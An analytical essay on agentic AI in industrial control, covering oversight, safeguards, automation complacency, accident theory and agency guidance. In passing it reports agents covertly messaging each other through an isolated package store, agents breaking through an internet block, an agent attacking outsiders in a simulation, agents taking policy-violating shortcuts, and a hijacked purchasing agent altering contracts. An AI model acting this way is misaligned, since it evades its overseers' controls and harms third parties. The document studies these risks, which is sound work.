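Giving an agent a new permission takes a minute, but verifying that the agent uses it safely can take months. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies, illustrates the danger with an invented company. To avoid friction, the company gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

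Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom than new users, but most of the agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues worked in short runs between human interventions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports from the same survey that 74% of systems relied mainly on human evaluation. Many teams apparently limit an agent's authority because they have no better way to check what it does.

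A plant could test whether its agents misuse permissions because their authority has outgrown verification. It would record when it granted each permission and how many hours of supervised operation came first. If agents misused old, well-tested permissions as often as new ones, this would be a poor explanation.

### Safeguards that add parts

A safeguard is also a component, with its own inputs and ways to fail. The agencies' guidance warns that planning, retrieval and execution agents can pass errors to one another until the whole system fails. Yet it also recommends having a second agent check new tasks, and having several agents agree before any action with moderate or high stakes.

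*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of AI agents misleading each other. An agent links a small change in a program's appearance to an unrelated problem report, and the programmer approves the link without checking it. The agent that summarises the change then describes the wrong problem, and the agent that picks reviewers chooses people with the wrong expertise. In a real case, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in the internal package store, which was part of the setup meant to keep them off the internet.

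Whether a safeguard is worth adding depends on how many failures it causes compared with how many it prevents. Suppose an agent sends ten dangerous commands in 1,000 hours. A checker stops nine of them but also blocks two commands that the plant urgently needs. That leaves three dangerous events instead of ten. If the checker blocked nine urgently needed commands instead of two, the plant would be no better off than without it.

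The measurements so far suggest that safeguards help. Xia's independent gate, for example, prevented nearly all the wrong approvals under attack, though it also rejected some safe requests. Results like this are evidence against the idea that safeguards cause most of the trouble. That idea would be more convincing if removing a check from a complicated system made it safer, but none of the tests discussed so far found that.

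### Supervision when failures are rare

Lisanne Bainbridge described the human side of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor it and step in when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, and they find it hard to keep watching when almost nothing happens. The more reliable the automation, the less prepared they are for the rare emergency. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adds another irony. A model focused on its assigned task may leave out a hazard that nobody asked about, and a person who trusts the model is less likely to notice the omission.

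Experiments support the concern that people rely too heavily on automated advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. It also describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI system.

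The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. According to the report, however, the strength of this bias towards accepting AI suggestions varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

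Supervising an agent may be harder than checking a single suggestion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. The paper also cites a comparison showing that systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. The two systems' accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but to make both reliable in 76% of cases, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

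These findings show that people rely too much on automation, but they concern effort, attitudes and methods of checking, whereas Bainbridge's argument depends on how rare failures are. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly argue that severe AI failures may be too rare to correct excessive trust, but they illustrate this with a schematic curve rather than data. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks or conceptual work, so it provides little evidence about real control rooms.

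An agent that is ten times as safe can leave a plant no safer if the operator stops checking its actions. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous actions a year and the operator catches nine, so one gets through. A better agent proposes only one a year. If the operator becomes careless and catches half of the dangerous actions, one gets through every two years on average, which is still an improvement. If the operator stops checking altogether, one gets through every year, the same as with the first agent.

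Researchers could test the explanation directly by planting errors in an agent's proposals, one in ten for some operators and one in a thousand for others. If both groups caught the same share, rarity would not be the cause. Anthropic's experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, even though they approved fewer steps in advance, which is already some evidence against a simple decline in attention.

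Speed can also overwhelm supervisors when failures are common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. Agents produce work faster than people can review it, and repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. When a robot has to react within milliseconds, even an attentive supervisor cannot intervene in time, so weak supervision cannot explain why its unsafe actions recur.

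### Curated tests and shared models

Teams that rank agents by completed tasks will tend to choose agents that take shortcuts, which is why ST-WebAgentBench also measures how often agents complete tasks without violating policies. The survey recommends that evaluations in all four fields report unsafe actions as well as completed tasks.

Because tests rely on curated cases, nobody knows how agents behave in rare conditions. This reliance explains the failures themselves less well. OpenAI and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra extensively for harmful behaviour, and it still attacked outsiders in a simulation. If a plant chose its agent by how often it completed unusual cases while following policy, and then saw as many unsafe actions as before, the choice of test would not be the cause.

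Shared models could also produce common-cause failures across several fields at once. If a power company and a drone operator build on the same model, both may inherit its weaknesses. These are harder to avoid by changing supplier because different models make some of the same errors. A faulty update to a popular framework could also affect several fields at once.

Reliance on a shared model may also affect the research itself. Four of the studies discussed earlier used GPT-4o: the poisoned email assistant, the sorting table, the toy rabbit with wet paint and the small robotic car. They are therefore less independent than their different settings make them appear. Other models did not always behave the same way. On the sorting table, the printed notes misled Qwen3-VL-32B far less often than GPT-4o.

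Shared models cannot fully explain the recurring failures, because similar ones occurred before such models existed. In 2018, for example, a Tesla running conventional software crashed in Mountain View while its driver was inattentive. If unrelated plants failed in the same way on the day their shared model changed, that would strongly suggest a common cause. A common cause would be less likely if plants with entirely different models and frameworks failed just as similarly.

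### Normal accidents or inadequate control

Two older theories of accidents offer more general explanations. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event triggers the next before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. He also warned that extra safety devices add complexity.

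Nancy Leveson, whose method of hazard analysis was applied to the two parallel power lines, argues that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe, often because a person or a program acts on an outdated picture of the situation. Complexity makes control harder, but engineers can still identify the limits and design the system to enforce them.

The theories lead to different expectations for agents.

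| Question | Perrow | Leveson |
|---|---|---|
| What would a second checking agent do? | Prevent some accidents but create new interactions that could cause others | Help if it enforces a specific limit and has its own information |
| What will investigators find? | Several small faults that nobody thought of together | A missing limit, or a controller with a false picture |
| What happens after the repair? | A different combination will eventually cause another accident | That hazard stays under control as long as the limit holds |
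| What helps most? | More time and separation between parts, or not building the system | Better limits and better feedback |

Anthropic's accidental break-ins fit Leveson's theory well, because the missing limit was a simple block on internet access. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit Perrow's better, because impossible tasks, a writable package store and agents inclined to help each other combined in a way that OpenAI had not expected. But Leveson could reply that feedback failed, because OpenAI received alarms weeks earlier and the people with authority to stop the tests did not understand them.

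Leveson's and Perrow's theories can each explain almost any accident afterwards, because investigators can nearly always find either a missing control or an unforeseen combination of failures. Predictions would be a better test. A team could list the unsafe commands and missing limits in an agent system, seal the list, and compare it with the incidents of the next few years. The result would favour Leveson if most incidents were on the list, and Perrow if well-controlled systems kept failing in unlisted ways, and did so more often the more tightly their parts were connected.

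Until someone does this, Leveson's approach is more useful for one agent with a few tools, since a team can examine every command that reaches the equipment. Perrow's warning matters more for hundreds of agents with shared storage, where nobody can list the possible interactions. Both theories support some of the same precautions, such as a delay between a command and its execution, which loosens the coupling and gives a controller time to use feedback.

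### What official guidance recommends

Government agencies have issued guidance without waiting for such evidence. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, dated 3 December 2025, is by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, because they can invent plausible but false information. It describes predictive models as typically used near the machinery, for example to spot anomalies, and language models as typically used in the business network, possibly on exported data.

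The agencies advise operators to ask first whether an established method would work. For operators that do use AI, they recommend sending data out of the control network instead of giving the AI system permanent access to that network, limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and keeping the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies also warn that AI can make actions more tightly coupled and so increase the risk of cascading failure, an argument close to Perrow's.

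*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six agencies on 1 May 2026, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It says organisations should start with little autonomy, extend it as evaluations allow and withdraw it after failures, and that an uncertain agent should stop and ask a person. The Australian Signals Directorate repeated on 24 July that organisations should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. On 11 August, after an incident involving an agent, it advised individuals as well to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve and monitor their actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks for "bounded planning", with defined decision points and approvals to prevent cascading errors.

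All of this advice favours bounded autonomy, but the May guidance is stricter than the survey by Al-Refai and colleagues. The May guidance would exclude an agent that switches lines on a live power grid, even if a person approved each command, because the task is not low-risk. The December guidance could allow such an agent if a person stays in the loop and the agent makes no safety decisions.

The advice is expert judgement, supported largely by reasoning and invented scenarios. The agreement between the two joint publications is weaker evidence than it appears, because all six agencies behind the May guidance had also signed the December one. Still, the agencies' caution seems sensible while nobody can calculate a failure rate for agents in a plant.

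The weakest part of the advice is its reliance on human approval. The agencies acknowledged in May that agents can outpace human monitoring, and warned in December that operators may lose the skills to run equipment manually. They suggest training operators to check AI output against their own senses or other sensors, such as a separate voltage reading. Approval can protect a plant only if operators are able to make such checks. Before letting an agent disconnect line B, an operator needs a load reading that does not come from the agent, and enough time to look at it.
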